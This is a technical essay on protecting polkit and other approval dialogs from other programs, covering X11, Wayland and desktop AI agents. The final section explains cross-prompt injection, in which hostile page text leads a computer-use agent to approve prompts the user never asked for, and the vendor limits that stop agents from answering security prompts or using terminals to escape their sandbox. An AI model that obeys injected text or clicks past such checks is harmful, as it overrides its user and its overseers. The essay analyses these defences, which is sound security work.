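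X11 undermines that reasoning because every other client on the display can observe the keys as the person types the password. From then on, programs in the login session may have the password too. Zeuthen also imagined an agent on a separate device, such as a USB gadget with a red button that programs can't press through XTEST.

### What a keyboard grab protects

Many password dialogs "grab" the keyboard, so the X server sends all key events to the dialog until the dialog releases it. A successful grab prevents the user from accidentally typing the password into another window. Red Hat's *polkit-gnome* describes a bug in which the polkit dialog appeared without keyboard focus and the typing went to the previously used window. If that window is a chat, the user may send the password to a colleague.

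A grab doesn't make typing private. Weimer (2005), in *Reminder*, warned developers who assumed it did that other clients can still query the server for which keys are down, which an expert had already pointed out in 1994. Other clients can also still read the screen, as Zawinski (2002) observed in *X-windows security in Gnome*. The server treats XTEST keystrokes like real ones, so a grab delivers them to the dialog along with the user's own.

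polkit's developers knew all this. Mena Quintero (2008) copied their notes on the GNOME dialog into a bug report. On October 12, 2007, Zeuthen made the dialog grab both pointer and keyboard. Three days later he dropped the keyboard grab, because it interfered with the Orca screen reader and wasn't a real security measure anyway. He restored it the same evening, after more testing suggested that Orca could cope. The following April, Zeuthen (2008), in *Pointer grabs causing accessibility issues! Why not deprecate them?*, explained that the grab was there to stop people from typing their password into a chat program. If the dialog couldn't get the grab in ten tries, it went ahead without one.

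Developers still disagree about whether password prompts should use grabs. The manual for GnuPG's password agent, quoted on a mailing list archived by Debian (2025), recommends a grab on X servers to prevent snooping, but the agent leaves it off by default. Dascalescu (2021), in *Auth dialog should be system-modal and grab all user input*, showed that another program could record a password typed into KDE's polkit dialog, and asked for a grab. Nate Graham of KDE replied that a grab would stop people from using a password manager while the dialog was open, and that GNOME's users constantly complained about this. Another participant tested gksudo, an older password prompt whose grab was supposed to protect it, and found that the keystrokes were still visible. By not adding a grab, KDE was therefore giving up protection against misdirected typing, but little protection against a hostile program.

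Grabs can also keep the prompt from appearing. According to a GNOME bug report, an application often still holds a grab from the button press that started the process. When polkit requests the dialog a split second later, GNOME Shell may be unable to show it.

### Trusted and untrusted clients

Wiggins proposed something close to a trusted path in 1996. A separate "security manager" would show whether the user's input was going to a trusted program, using a window that no other client could cover. EROS reserved part of the screen for a similar purpose in 2004. The SECURITY extension, which the X Consortium standardized in November 1996, had no such window and used a simpler scheme with two classes of client (Wiggins, 1996, *Security Extension Specification*).

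Whether a client is trusted or untrusted depends on the authorization it presents when it connects. Trusted clients can do everything they could do before. An untrusted client can't copy a trusted client's window. While the user is typing into a trusted window, an untrusted client can't grab the keyboard or take the focus, and if it checks which keys are down, the server reports that none are. The server also hides from untrusted clients every extension that isn't considered safe.

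This would protect a trusted polkit dialog quite well if every other client on the display were untrusted. But untrusted clients have no protection from each other. Wiggins called the division into two groups an initial design and wanted room for more, but there are still only two.

Running ordinary programs as untrusted also breaks many of them. Peter Hofmann tried it in 2025, according to OSNews, and Firefox ran without trouble. But untrusted programs could use only two other extensions, neither of them XTEST, so they lost display scaling, correct keyboard layouts and 3D acceleration. Text copied from an untrusted program couldn't be pasted anywhere else.

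Packard thought the hard part was deciding which programs to restrict. A window manager and a game use the same protocol, but the window manager legitimately needs broad access to other clients' windows. In *Securing X*, the slides for a talk, Packard suggested making most clients untrusted and labelling the exceptions. The slides also note that turning off the testing extensions and restricting who can monitor input "breaks accessibility", the problem that Microsoft solved with UI Access.

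### Hooks without a policy

The X Access Control Extension (XACE) was a more flexible attempt. It adds hooks, points in the server's code where a security module can examine a request and refuse it. *X Access Control Extension Specification* explains that XACE enforces access decisions but doesn't make them. Without a module and a policy, the hooks allow every request.

Two projects gave some reason to think a policy could work. Solaris Trusted Extensions is a system for organizations that label information by sensitivity. According to Oracle's documentation, its X server keeps programs with different labels apart. Some XACE hooks came from that server's code. *Application of the Flask Architecture to the X Window System Server* describes how Walsh, at the US National Security Agency, extended the access controls of SELinux, a Linux security module, to the X server.

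Mainstream desktops didn't take this up. In *The Linux Security Circus*, published by Invisible Things Lab in April 2011, the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska wrote that graphical programs on the same X server aren't isolated from each other, even if they run under different user accounts or in a sandbox. Readers could use a standard diagnostic tool to confirm that an ordinary program can read a root password typed into another window. Rutkowska placed little blame on X's designers, who had built it for other conditions, and faulted the Linux community for continuing to use it unchanged. Rutkowska added that Windows had at least attempted such isolation since Vista.

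An alarmed reader filed a report, *GUI/App level isolation in Xserver/Linux* (marek, 2011), with X.Org, which maintains the server. It ended with the status "works for me". X.Org's default server doesn't separate clients, so there is no boundary between them that X.Org could promise to repair.

Intel's Tiago Vignatti objected that Rutkowska had missed the point of XACE and built a separate mechanism instead (Vignatti (2012), in *Passive and active attacks via X11. Is Wayland any better?*). But Rutkowska had discussed XACE under the original post, first calling it dead, then correcting this to say that X.Org had merged it but apparently nobody used it. A later essay, *X11 myth*, went further than Vignatti and argued that X11 with XACE and SELinux ends up more secure than its successor, Wayland. Its author changed a few lines of the server so that a keylogger received only keys typed into its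 own windows, while the window manager kept its global access and other clients needed no changes.

The demonstration shows that the X server can withhold keystrokes, but a desktop would need much more, including rules for screenshots, the clipboard, synthetic input and accessibility tools, and somebody to maintain those rules as programs change. XACE also had gaps. It could control access to some extensions only by blocking them entirely, and its specification called for reworking how the server delivers events.

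The benefit was also uncertain. A commenter on the OSNews article pointed out that programs running under one Linux account can already change each other's files and settings, so separating their windows achieves little unless something also confines the programs. By the time sandboxes for desktop applications were spreading, developers were working on a replacement for X11. Few desktops adopted XACE, probably because it required a lot of work for partial protection on a system developers expected to replace.

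### One server per group of programs

Nested servers avoid the need for a detailed policy. A nested X server is a program that draws into a window on the main display. Clients connected to it share its keyboard and screen but can't see what the user types elsewhere. SELinux's maintainer, Dan Walsh, chose this method for a sandbox that gives each application its own nested server. According to Rutkowska, he explained in his slides that "Xace doesn't work".

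Rutkowska's own operating system, Qubes, gives each virtual machine its own X server and never lets the programs inside connect to the main one. A small program passes their windows to the main server using a much simpler protocol. Rutkowska considered this safer than the SELinux sandbox, whose nested servers used the full X protocol to communicate with the main server. Qubes also had a secure way to copy and paste between virtual machines. But programs in the same virtual machine can still spy on one another.

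Programs in a nested X server cannot reach a password dialog on the main server. Zeuthen planned the reverse arrangement, with the dialog on the separate server. In 2009 he described a "secure desktop session", essentially the same as the Windows secure desktop, with its own X server and only a few trusted programs. The computer would switch to this session whenever polkit needed a password, and cautious organizations could require a secure attention key.

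Matthew Paul Thomas objected in the discussion that a dialog that blocks the whole screen stops people from reading the help or asking a friend whether to type their password. Zeuthen thought they could cancel, ask and try again, and feared that a dialog left open for half an hour would teach people to type passwords into any window. GNOME eventually moved the dialog into its shell, the program that draws the desktop, and a developer closed the discussion as obsolete in 2014.

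### Desktops that still offer X11

GNOME disabled its X11 session by default in version 49 (September 2025) and removed it in version 50 (March 2026). KDE announced in November 2025 that Plasma 6.8 would also drop its X11 session, and that it would support the session in earlier versions into early 2027. Among the better-known desktops, that leaves Xfce, Cinnamon and MATE with X11 sessions in late 2026. Older Linux releases still in use can also run GNOME or Plasma on X11. Old X11 programs still run on the newest desktops through a compatibility server called Xwayland.

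### The four questions on X11

Any client on the same display can read a polkit dialog, including the keys that the user types into it.

A client can click any button in the dialog and type into its password box. If it doesn't have the password, it can record the user typing it into one genuine prompt. Windows and macOS prevent this by default.

An X11 client can easily imitate an approval dialog because it can cover the whole screen and draw anything on it. Making a genuine polkit dialog show false text is harder, because the text normally comes from a file installed with the privileged service, not from the program making the request.

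A program can sometimes perform a privileged action without a prompt. An administrator can write rules that allow an action outright, and some policies keep an approval for a short time, typically five minutes. During that time the same program can repeat the same kind of action with different details. If the policy for formatting drives works this way, a program approved to format one drive can then format another. A root terminal left open on the display is more dangerous, because a program that can type into it doesn't need polkit.

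## Wayland, where the compositor routes input

On X11, a program can type into a root terminal by sending the display server a request. Wayland, the protocol that has replaced X11 on GNOME and KDE Plasma, has no such request. The compositor, which draws the screen, also routes each key press and click to an application. Applications connect to the compositor as clients, as they did to the X server, but can request much less from it.

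People still need remote support, automation and on-screen keyboards, so developers have added several ways for software to generate input. The safety of an approval dialog on Wayland depends mainly on these additions, which vary by desktop.

### From a key press to one window

Suppose someone types a letter into a text editor while a chat program is open next to it. According to the project's own book, which opens with Wayland's *Preface* (2012), the letter travels like this:

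1. The kernel gets the key press from the keyboard and passes it to the compositor.
2. The compositor works out which window should receive it. A key press goes to the window with keyboard focus. For a click, the compositor consults its own record of what is where on the screen.
3. The compositor sends the event to the program that owns the window, in this case the editor.
4. The editor draws the letter and reports which area of its window has changed, and the compositor updates the screen.

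The chat program receives nothing. It has no request for checking which keys are down, and it can't copy the editor's window because clients have no access to one another's windows. A Wayland client can't find out where its own window is on the screen. It also can't locate the "Allow" button in another program's dialog, and the core protocol has no request for generating a click.

Clients can't grab the keyboard either. But a menu should close when the user clicks elsewhere, so Wayland lets a client open a pop-up that temporarily captures the pointer. The client must supply the serial number of the click or key press that led to the pop-up. The stated purpose is to avoid timing errors, but the number also ties the request to something the user did, much as EROS tied pasting to a user action.

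On X11, the automation tool xdotool could find a window by its title, move it and type into it under almost any window manager. Its author complains in *Exploring the Fragmentation of Wayland, an xdotool adventure* that Wayland took away everything it could do. Ordinary users lost features too. Ubuntu made Wayland the default in 2017 but went back to X11 in its next release because screen sharing and remote desktop didn't work yet.

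### The 2014 debate on privileged clients

Wayland's developers were already arguing about such programs in the winter of 2013–14. Maarten Baert, who had written a screen recorder with about 13,000 installations on Ubuntu alone, wanted a way to authorize it under Wayland. In *Authorized clients*, Baert (2014) called the restrictions under discussion impractical, while Martin Peres (2014) worried about a program that runs under the user's own account, sends screenshots to a remote server and waits for bank details to appear.

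*Wayland Compositors* (Peres, February 2014) summarized the options. An administrator could decide in advance which programs may capture the screen or generate input, but a malicious program might misuse a badly written one that has permission. The compositor could instead follow what the user wants at that moment, for example by starting the screenshot tool itself when the user presses Print Screen, or by showing a prompt.

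Peres wanted compositors to support both methods, with an indicator showing which programs had special access and a button to revoke it. A shared library, "Wayland Security Modules", would answer each request with accept, deny or prompt. It resembled XACE, an X11 extension that provided hooks but rarely had a policy to use them. Peres considered prompts a last resort, because studies had found that people who frequently see them always agree.

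The library was still only an idea. In *The status of Wayland security*, Edge (2014) pointed out that Linux kernel developers had found it somewhere between very difficult and impossible to agree on security policies.

Wayland's developers didn't reach one either, and compositors took different approaches. Sway, a compositor built on the wlroots library, listed each program's permissions in a file. Its screen locker, for instance, needed permission to lock the screen and use the keyboard. Sway's developers removed the manual for this system in May 2018.

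KDE adopted advance approval in 2019. According to KDE's *Allow blacklisting some wayland interfaces*, KWin, Plasma's compositor, withholds certain interfaces from a program unless its desktop file requests them. This file describes the program to the application menu. The Linux distribution openSUSE soon turned the check off, and its *Bypass wayland interface blacklisting* (2019) says the check "isn't worth anything" and broke some applications. KWin still has the check, and LizardByte's *kwin::screencast_permission_helper_t Class Reference* describes how a game-streaming program satisfies it.

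There has been more agreement about sandboxed programs, which run with restricted access to the rest of the system. A sandbox can label its programs' connections so that the compositor recognizes them and limits what they can do, as wayland.app's *Security context* explains. For example, the Umbriel compositor withholds screen capture and virtual input from sandboxed programs, according to Noctalia's *Sandboxed Wayland clients*.

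But the compositors still have no common list of what to withhold. *Document security considerations of protocols*, a request to the maintainers of Wayland's extensions, proposes one. It lists sending text to other clients as fully privileged and has question marks after several other entries.

### Asking through a portal

The most widely supported way for programs to generate input on Wayland is through a portal, a desktop service through which an application requests a restricted ability. The portal for generating input is called RemoteDesktop, but it also serves programs that only automate the local computer.

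Synergy, which lets one keyboard and mouse operate several computers, uses the portal on the computer it controls. The exchange goes as follows, according to Flatpak's *Remote Desktop*:

1. Synergy asks the portal to create a session.
2. It requests device types, such as a keyboard and a pointer. It can also request the screen's contents and the clipboard in the same session.
3. When Synergy starts the session, the portal normally shows a dialog in which the user chooses what to share.
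4. The portal reports the user's choice, and Synergy can generate input only for the devices the user allowed.

The choice of devices affects which approval dialogs a program can complete. A program that controls only the pointer could click "Allow", but it couldn't type a password unless an on-screen keyboard were available.

A program can ask the portal to remember the permission while the program runs or until the user revokes it, and then receives a token to present next time. Each token is supposed to work only once, which would limit the value of a stolen copy, but both GNOME and KDE appeared to accept the same token repeatedly, according to the KDE bug report *Persistence in the remote desktop portal does not work across reboots*. The report's title also indicates that KDE lost permissions after a reboot that it should have kept.

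KDE used to give unsandboxed programs access regardless. It removed this exception when it added saved permissions, according to KDE's *RemoteDesktop*.

Without saved permissions, people tire of the prompts. In *Plans for Wayland permission dialogs*, Bolton (2025) reported sometimes seeing hundreds a day while developing Synergy, and admitted to often accepting them without checking which program had triggered them, as Peres had feared. Bolton also wrote a tool that accepts the dialogs automatically, but urged people not to use it because it weakens their security.

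In August 2025, a maintainer of Deskflow, the community project behind Synergy, added support for the tokens, and GNOME could then remember the user's choice. xdotool's author, testing on GNOME 48, had found no way to make a permission permanent, possibly because a program has to request and store a token before the desktop can offer to remember the choice.

### Synthetic input inside the compositor

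Once the user agrees, the portal can connect the program to the compositor through libei, a library for emulated input. The program sends clicks and key presses through one half of the library, and the compositor receives them through the other. After the portal hands over the connection, the program and compositor communicate directly and the portal has no further influence, according to the project's description of *libei*.

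Emulated input arrives on a separate channel from physical devices, and each program has its own emulated devices, so the compositor can always identify which program sent a click. It can show a warning while emulated input is active, pause a program's devices or discard its events. The X11 server could not usefully do any of this with XTEST.

The compositor normally feeds the events it accepts into the same stream as real input. Applications that receive these events can't distinguish them from a person's key presses, according to the *EI Protocol documentation*. Under X11, xterm could at least reject events the server had marked as coming from another client. A Wayland application has to rely on the compositor to decide which events to accept.

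A program outside a sandbox has no reliable identity, and the simplest solution that libei's developers suggest is for the program to announce its own name. A contributor to *Using libei to support accessibility functionality on Wayland* thought libei suited accessibility tools that monitor and generate key presses, but said that authentication was unresolved and that reserving keys for a screen reader might need another mechanism. On Windows, accessibility tools can get the UI Access flag if they meet fixed conditions.

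### Protocols for virtual keyboards and pointers

Some compositors bypass the portal and extend the Wayland protocol with their own requests for generating input. KDE's extension, "fake input", was created for testing and for phones that act as a touchpad. To use it, a program gives its name and its reason, which the compositor may pass to the user. According to wayland.app's *Fake input manager*, the interface is "very privileged", regular programs must not use it, and the compositor should not trust the input it receives through it. KWin's desktop-file check covers this interface.

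According to Sway's *Releases*, Sway accepts virtual keyboards and pointers and marks them as virtual internally. To an application, they work much like physical devices, but a program written for the protocols that create them may not work on other compositors. In August 2026, a user's log in *Permission dialogs not showing anymore on Plasma* showed that a mouse-sharing program did not find the wlroots pointer protocol on Plasma.

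GNOME's developers did not want to support such protocols at all, as the Xwayland developer Olivier Fourdan, in *WIP*, noted.

### XTEST requests from older programs

Xwayland, the compatibility server for X11 programs, is an ordinary Wayland client and doesn't control the input devices. So for a long time, xdotool could use XTEST to send keys to other X11 programs but could not move the real pointer or type into a Wayland window. Fourdan found this confusing and proposed sending XTEST requests through the portal.

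When xdotool presses a key on GNOME, Xwayland now requests a session from the RemoteDesktop portal, the user sees a prompt, and Xwayland then sends the key to the compositor through libei. xdotool's author compared this chain to a Rube Goldberg machine. The prompt reads "Allow remote interaction", although the command comes from the same computer. It reappeared every few minutes.

Zvegintsev (2025), in *Automated testing with XTEST wired to the libEI*, reported that the approval didn't survive a restart and could expire when idle, which effectively blocked automated testing on a new version of Oracle's Linux. Fourdan (2025), writing under the same title, explained that saving the approval might be unwise. Xwayland makes the request on behalf of an X11 program, so a saved token could give every X11 program unrestricted access at any time.

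Xwayland does separate X11 programs to some extent. It opens a new session for each program but reuses an earlier session if the command line matches, according to Redondo's *xwayland*, a proposal to turn on the same route in KWin. This spares xdotool users a prompt for every command, but a command line is much weaker identification than the code signature that macOS checks.

The portal route is optional. *xwayland* explains that its developers left it off by default because it breaks when one compositor runs inside another. The portal belongs to the whole session, so the input would go to the wrong place. GNOME's compositor turns the route on except when compositors are nested, according to GNOME's *xwayland*. The distribution also has to build Xwayland with the feature, which Debian's developers added to their package in November 2025 (Astone, 2025, *Enable input emulation through XDG Desktop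 Portal*).

If the route is off, XTEST still works between X11 programs without a prompt. An X11 password dialog is then about as exposed to other X11 programs as it was before Wayland.

### Virtual devices below the compositor

All the routes described so far go through the compositor, which can refuse the input. A uinput virtual keyboard instead sends its key presses through the kernel, and they reach the compositor along with those of the physical keyboard. According to libei's developers, such devices also work on a text console with no desktop running.

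The only barrier is the device file's permissions, which normally restrict access to root. The automation program AutoKey, like Spokenly, relaxes these permissions to work around its problems with Wayland.

AutoKey expands abbreviations and runs scripts when the user presses a shortcut, so it has to see every key and type into any window. According to its technical notes, AutoKey now replaces the X11 features it lost by reading the kernel's keyboard and mouse devices directly and typing through a virtual device. Its installer gives the "input" group access to the virtual-device file and adds the user to that group. It finds and moves windows with an extension on GNOME and scripts on Plasma.

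As of March 2026, phrases, abbreviations, shortcuts and scripts worked again on both desktops, but recording and replaying mouse movements did not, according to AutoKey's *What Works &amp; What Does Not*.

AutoKey's workaround grants more access than the portal would have. The portal requests approval for one program and lets the user choose which devices it controls. AutoKey's group permission, like Spokenly's, covers every unconfined program the user runs, and the compositor can't identify which of them sent a keystroke. AutoKey's developers had little choice if they wanted one method that worked on several desktops, but a restriction meant to stop programs from spying on each other led to a broader permission with no prompt.

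### GNOME, Plasma and Sway

The desktops also differ in which program draws the polkit password dialog. GNOME Shell, which includes GNOME's compositor, draws its own. Plasma uses a separate background program, packaged in Guix as *polkit-kde-agent*, which connects to KWin as a client. Debian's *Virtual Package* lists both among the packages that can provide the dialog.

Sway users choose a separate program themselves. ArchWiki lists about nine, including LXQt's, which its developers also designed to work outside the LXQt desktop.

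| | GNOME | KDE Plasma | Sway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input through the portal and libei | Yes | Yes | wlroots had no plans for libei in 2024 |
| Own protocol for synthetic input | No | Fake input, subject to the desktop-file check | Virtual keyboard and virtual pointer |
| XTEST from X11 programs | Through the portal, with a prompt | Through the portal, with a prompt | Probably reaches only other X11 programs |
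| Who draws the polkit dialog | GNOME Shell | A separate client | A separate client of the user's choice |

The wlroots entry comes from *Tracking issue for portal support*, a list of which projects had adopted libei. The entry below Sway's protocols is inferred from Xwayland's default.

Sway restricts unsandboxed programs the least of the three. Its virtual-keyboard protocol has no equivalent of the portal's prompt, and it no longer has per-program permissions. For sandboxed programs, Sway 1.11 made the sandbox's labels available to the user's own tools.

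### Whether approved input reaches the password dialog

Suppose the user has allowed a remote-support program to control the keyboard and pointer through the portal. Later, the disk utility from the X11 example asks to format a drive, and polkit's dialog appears. Can the remote-support program type into that dialog?

Only the compositor can prevent emulated keys from answering an authorization dialog. On Plasma and Sway, the dialog is an ordinary client and can't distinguish emulated keys from real ones, so it can't filter them out. The compositor can distinguish them, but it would also have to recognize which window is the authorization dialog. This is easier on GNOME because the same program draws the dialog and routes the input.

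libei's developers had this use in mind. They give the example of a compositor that discards all emulated input while a password prompt has focus. But libei only makes this possible and doesn't require it, and Flatpak's description of the portal doesn't mention authorization dialogs.

GNOME blocks remote access when the screen is locked. Ådahl (2020), in *js/main*, made GNOME Shell suspend remote access whenever the state of the session rules out screen recording. According to a report to GNOME, a user who tried to connect to a locked computer got the error "Session creation inhibited". A developer explained in Red Hat's bug tracker that unlocking the computer remotely could expose the session to anyone standing at it. That reason doesn't apply to a polkit dialog, and Ådahl's change has no condition for one.

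Some remote users do see these dialogs. In GNOME's *Shell dialogs not requested by the user may steal keyboard focus*, one complained of being bombarded with "Authentication required" messages that block the whole desktop. But the complaint covers tools such as X2Go, which don't depend on the portal, so it doesn't establish what happens in sessions that do.

Until the desktops document a block, it is safer to assume that approved input reaches the dialog. A block would also cause a problem when only the support technician knows the administrator's password, as in the Windows Remote Assistance example, because the technician could no longer enter it.

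The program still needs that password, which is harder to get on Wayland than on X11. A program with permission to generate input through the portal has to request permission to read the physical keyboard separately. Zeuthen's argument for passwords, that the person has information that the programs in the session lack, is therefore much stronger on Wayland. It fails again on a computer where any program can read the keyboard's device file.

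### Files and processes of the same user

Wayland controls what programs can do to each other through the display, but programs running under the same account can still change each other's files and settings and interfere with each other's startup, as they can on X11.

Peres acknowledged in 2014 that a program started in a tampered environment could have its input intercepted, but left this out of the discussion because he considered it outside the compositor's role. As a partial remedy, he proposed that the compositor launch privileged programs itself, so that it controlled their starting environment.

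A participant in KDE's review of the desktop-file check raised the same issue, and Edmundson (2019), in *Allow blacklisting some wayland interfaces*, called it out of scope. He wrote that KDE shouldn't pretend it could completely protect people from unsandboxed code running under their own account. This is about as close as the Wayland desktops come to Microsoft's statements on security boundaries, but it is a developer's comment rather than a published policy.

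A sandbox closes much of this gap if it restricts files and processes as well as the connection to the compositor. The program then has to use the portal for input, and the compositor can deny it access to the more powerful protocols. Programs installed in the traditional way don't have these restrictions.

### The four questions on Wayland

An ordinary Wayland client can't read a polkit dialog or the password the user types into it. A program with permission to record the screen may see the dialog, and one that can read the kernel's input devices gets the password.

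A client also can't answer the dialog through the core protocol. It may be able to do so with the portal's permission or through a compositor's virtual-keyboard protocol, and a program with access to uinput can type into the dialog like a physical keyboard. With any of these methods, the program still needs the password. The portal's own consent dialog requires only a click, so it protects less against a program that can already generate input.

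A client can still easily imitate an approval dialog. On Plasma and Sway, the genuine polkit dialog is a client's window, and another client can draw one just like it. GNOME's dialog blocks the rest of the desktop, but a client can mimic that with a full-screen picture. The portal's prompts can also identify the requester poorly when no one is trying to deceive the user. When xdotool's author tried XTEST on Plasma, the prompt named "transient" as the application that wanted to control the input devices.

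A program can get some of the same results without any dialog by changing the files of other programs the same user runs. If an installer has made the virtual-device file accessible, the program can also control the keyboard and pointer without going through the portal.

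## AI agents that operate the desktop

macOS and Wayland keep most programs from operating one another's windows. A computer-use agent, an AI system that reads the screen and operates applications with pointer and keyboard actions, needs exactly that ability, so the people who install one grant it on purpose. Sooner or later the agent's work brings up an approval dialog. The agent can find the "Allow" button, and it has a reason to press it, because the dialog is holding up its task.

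Agents may also follow instructions that don't come from the user. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns of "cross-prompt injection", in which malicious text in a document or window overrides what the user told the agent to do. A web page could include such text to make an agent approve something the user never asked for.

Developers can run an AI agent that operates the desktop in the user's session, on the same desktop as the user's windows and prompts, or give it a separate account and session.

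### Codex in the user's session

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can operate other apps on a Mac only after the user installs a plugin and grants the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use*. OpenAI recommends the feature for work that command-line tools can't do, such as reproducing a bug that only appears in a graphical interface.

With these permissions, macOS lets Codex operate nearly everything on the computer. Codex adds its own narrower approvals. It asks the user before using each app, unless the user has chosen "Always allow" for that app. OpenAI says Codex can see and act only in the apps the user has allowed. Separate settings cover shell commands and file changes.

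If a user allows Codex to use a spreadsheet app, macOS would also let it read their mail, and only Codex's own approval system prevents this.

OpenAI bars Codex's agent from operating terminals or Codex itself, because doing so could bypass Codex's security policies. The agent could use a terminal to type commands that its sandbox would have blocked, or click "Always allow" in its own approval dialog.

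OpenAI also says that the feature can't authenticate as an administrator or approve security and privacy prompts, and still listed both limits in June 2026.

### Who enforces the limit on prompts

OpenAI doesn't explain what stops Codex at these prompts. For administrator prompts, the main barrier is that macOS requires a password or a fingerprint. Codex has neither unless the user has left the password somewhere it can read.

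Privacy prompts require only a click, and macOS probably accepts a click from an app with the Accessibility permission. The limit on privacy prompts therefore probably comes from Codex rather than macOS. The ban on terminals supports this. The Accessibility permission long covered every app on the Mac, so OpenAI had to enforce the ban itself.

A rule built into the product protects people only from that product. Another agent with the same two permissions may have no such rule, and macOS would give it the same access. OpenAI could also accidentally weaken its rule in an update, and Apple would have no reason to treat the result as a flaw in macOS.

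How the rule is enforced also matters. If code checks every click and blocks those on system approval prompts, a web page can't get one approved by manipulating the model. If the rule is only an instruction to the model, cross-prompt injection might override it. OpenAI hasn't said which it uses, though the word "can't" suggests code.

Even a reliable ban on agents answering permission prompts doesn't cover System Settings, where Mac users grant some of the most powerful permissions. OpenAI advises people to stay present when Codex works with security, privacy or credential-related settings, which suggests that Codex can reach them. If a user allows it to operate System Settings, the remaining protections are the user's attention and the password that macOS requires for some changes.

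If the per-app limits in the test version of macOS 27.3 also cover system prompts, macOS would block Codex's clicks on those prompts even if Codex's own check failed.

The product's limit is still useful because most agents that reach a prompt are only carrying out a task, and they should stop and wait for the user. The limit is much weaker protection against an attacker who has gained control of the agent.

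### Unlocking the Mac for an agent

At first, Codex could operate a Mac only while it was unlocked. The heise online article *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* called this requirement insecure. In May 2026 OpenAI added "locked use", which lets people send Codex a task from their phone and have it operate a Mac whose screen is locked.

The two macOS permissions aren't enough for this. Codex also installs an authorization plug-in, a component that takes part in the macOS unlocking procedure. The user has to turn on locked use in the Codex settings beforehand. A task then runs like this:

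1. The user sends the task from another device. When the task needs an app on the locked Mac, Codex tries to unlock it.
2. Codex checks whether the attempt belongs to an active, trusted stretch of computer use. If it doesn't, Codex refuses, and someone has to unlock the Mac by hand.
3. If the check succeeds, the Mac unlocks temporarily. The authorization lasts only a short time and applies only to that attempt.
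4. Codex covers every display while it works. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* describes an overlay with the words "Codex is Using Your Mac".
5. If Codex detects local keyboard or pointer input, it locks the Mac again. It won't unlock the Mac automatically until someone has unlocked it by hand.

OpenAI says that other apps and local processes can't use this mechanism to unlock the computer. macOS supports the plug-in, but OpenAI's code determines whether an unlock attempt is legitimate, so users have to trust that code with their lock screen.

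OpenAI's covered displays and automatic relocking are a reasonable response to the risk that led GNOME to block remote access to locked computers. They are also safer than leaving a Mac unlocked on a desk all day.

Locked use makes an unlocked session weaker evidence that someone is present. An unlocked Mac normally means that someone with the password or the right fingerprint was there, probably recently. With locked use, the session can be unlocked while its owner is in another city. If another app then requests microphone access, the prompt appears in that session with the screen covered and nobody in front of it.

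Codex isn't supposed to answer that prompt, but other programs with permission to generate clicks may be running in the same session. OpenAI's safeguards deal with people near the Mac and programs that try to unlock it, but not with programs already running in the session.

In a trusted path, input from a physical keyboard is good evidence that the user is present. Under the relocking rule, however, Codex treats that input during locked use as a sign that a stranger may be at the desk. The owner therefore can't click "Allow" on a waiting prompt while the Mac is covered. They have to unlock it first, and unlocking provides evidence that the right person is present.

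### The same agent on Windows

OpenAI also brought computer use to Windows in May 2026. According to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use*, Codex works on the active desktop there, moving the pointer and taking over the foreground. The user can't keep working in the same session, and the computer has to stay unlocked if they step away.

Windows itself does more than macOS to keep Codex from approving system prompts. If Codex runs with ordinary rights, it can't see or click an elevation prompt on the secure desktop, regardless of OpenAI's built-in rules.

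Codex's own approval dialogs are probably easier to attack on Windows than on a Mac, because another ordinary program on Windows might be able to press their buttons without the permission that macOS would require.

The user can also respond to Codex's prompts in the ChatGPT app on a phone. A program on the PC can't press a button on a phone, so this comes close to the separate approval device that Zeuthen, polkit's author, imagined in 2009. But the phone shows only what Codex reports, and someone still has to be at the PC to answer a Windows elevation prompt.

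On Windows, the sandbox for Codex's shell commands uses a private desktop by default, according to OpenAI's documentation. A script written by the model therefore can't press buttons in the user's windows. Users can turn the private desktop off if it causes compatibility problems. Computer use can't be isolated this strictly because it has to reach the user's windows.

### A separate session on Windows

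Some developers run the whole agent outside the user's desktop. According to Holmwood's *MXC Internals* (2026), Claude Cowork, from the AI company Anthropic, runs its agent in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. Code confined to that virtual machine cannot directly click a prompt on the user's desktop.

Microsoft's version is the agent workspace, which it announced in October 2025 and offered to a limited group of testers. The first feature to use it was Copilot Actions, an experimental part of Microsoft's AI assistant that clicks, types and scrolls through apps. The workspace is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which makes it available to every user of the computer. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reported that Microsoft advised turning it on only if you understand the risks.

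Each agent gets what Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) calls a "separate standard account". The agent works in its own Windows session with its own desktop, while the user continues working in theirs. Windows treats the agent as another user, so someone who tries to shut down the computer while Copilot Actions is active may see a warning that somebody else is still using the PC.

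The agent can use any app installed for all users. It has limited access to the user's own files and can request six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning on the workspace was enough to give agents access to these folders. By December 2025, Microsoft had added a consent dialog, and users could choose whether each agent always had access, had to ask every time or never had access.

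Microsoft also uses agent sessions to run connectors, which are small servers that link an agent to an app or a system tool. A connector can use the internet and run programs within its session, but Microsoft says it can't directly reach the user's credentials, settings or open windows.

Consent for connectors is broader than it may appear. When a user grants file access, Windows gives it to the app that hosts the agent, and every connector the app uses gets the same access. Approving "node" on a Mac causes a similar problem. Windows also has a setting, meant for testing, that runs connectors with fewer protections. Connectors that aren't packaged in the required way can run only when this setting is on.

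Running an agent in a separate session protects much more than the elevation prompt. The user's session has its own windows, clipboard and input devices, so the agent has no ordinary way to click a bank's "Confirm" button or approve a folder-access dialog there. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says that separate sessions mitigate false windows and injected input.

Microsoft also makes a firmer promise for its experimental AI agent workspace than for User Account Control or Administrator protection. It says that the workspace relies on "recognized security boundaries" and that it will defend them under its usual servicing criteria. This fits the design, because the agent has its own account and session, and the criteria already cover both kinds of separation.

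The commitment covers the separation, but it can't guarantee that the agent won't misuse the access it has. An agent that is allowed to write to the Downloads folder can leave a harmful file there, and if the user opens that file, it runs with the user's rights.

### When an app in the workspace asks for elevation

Microsoft hasn't documented what happens when an installer in the workspace requests administrator rights, but its general rules leave few possibilities.

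According to Microsoft's *Understand UAC elevation prompts*, Windows by default asks standard users for an administrator's credentials when a task needs administrator rights. The agent has a standard account, so this rule should apply to it too. If Windows does treat agents like other standard users, an agent can't gain administrator rights with a click at any of the UAC slider's four positions, even if the person who started it is an administrator.

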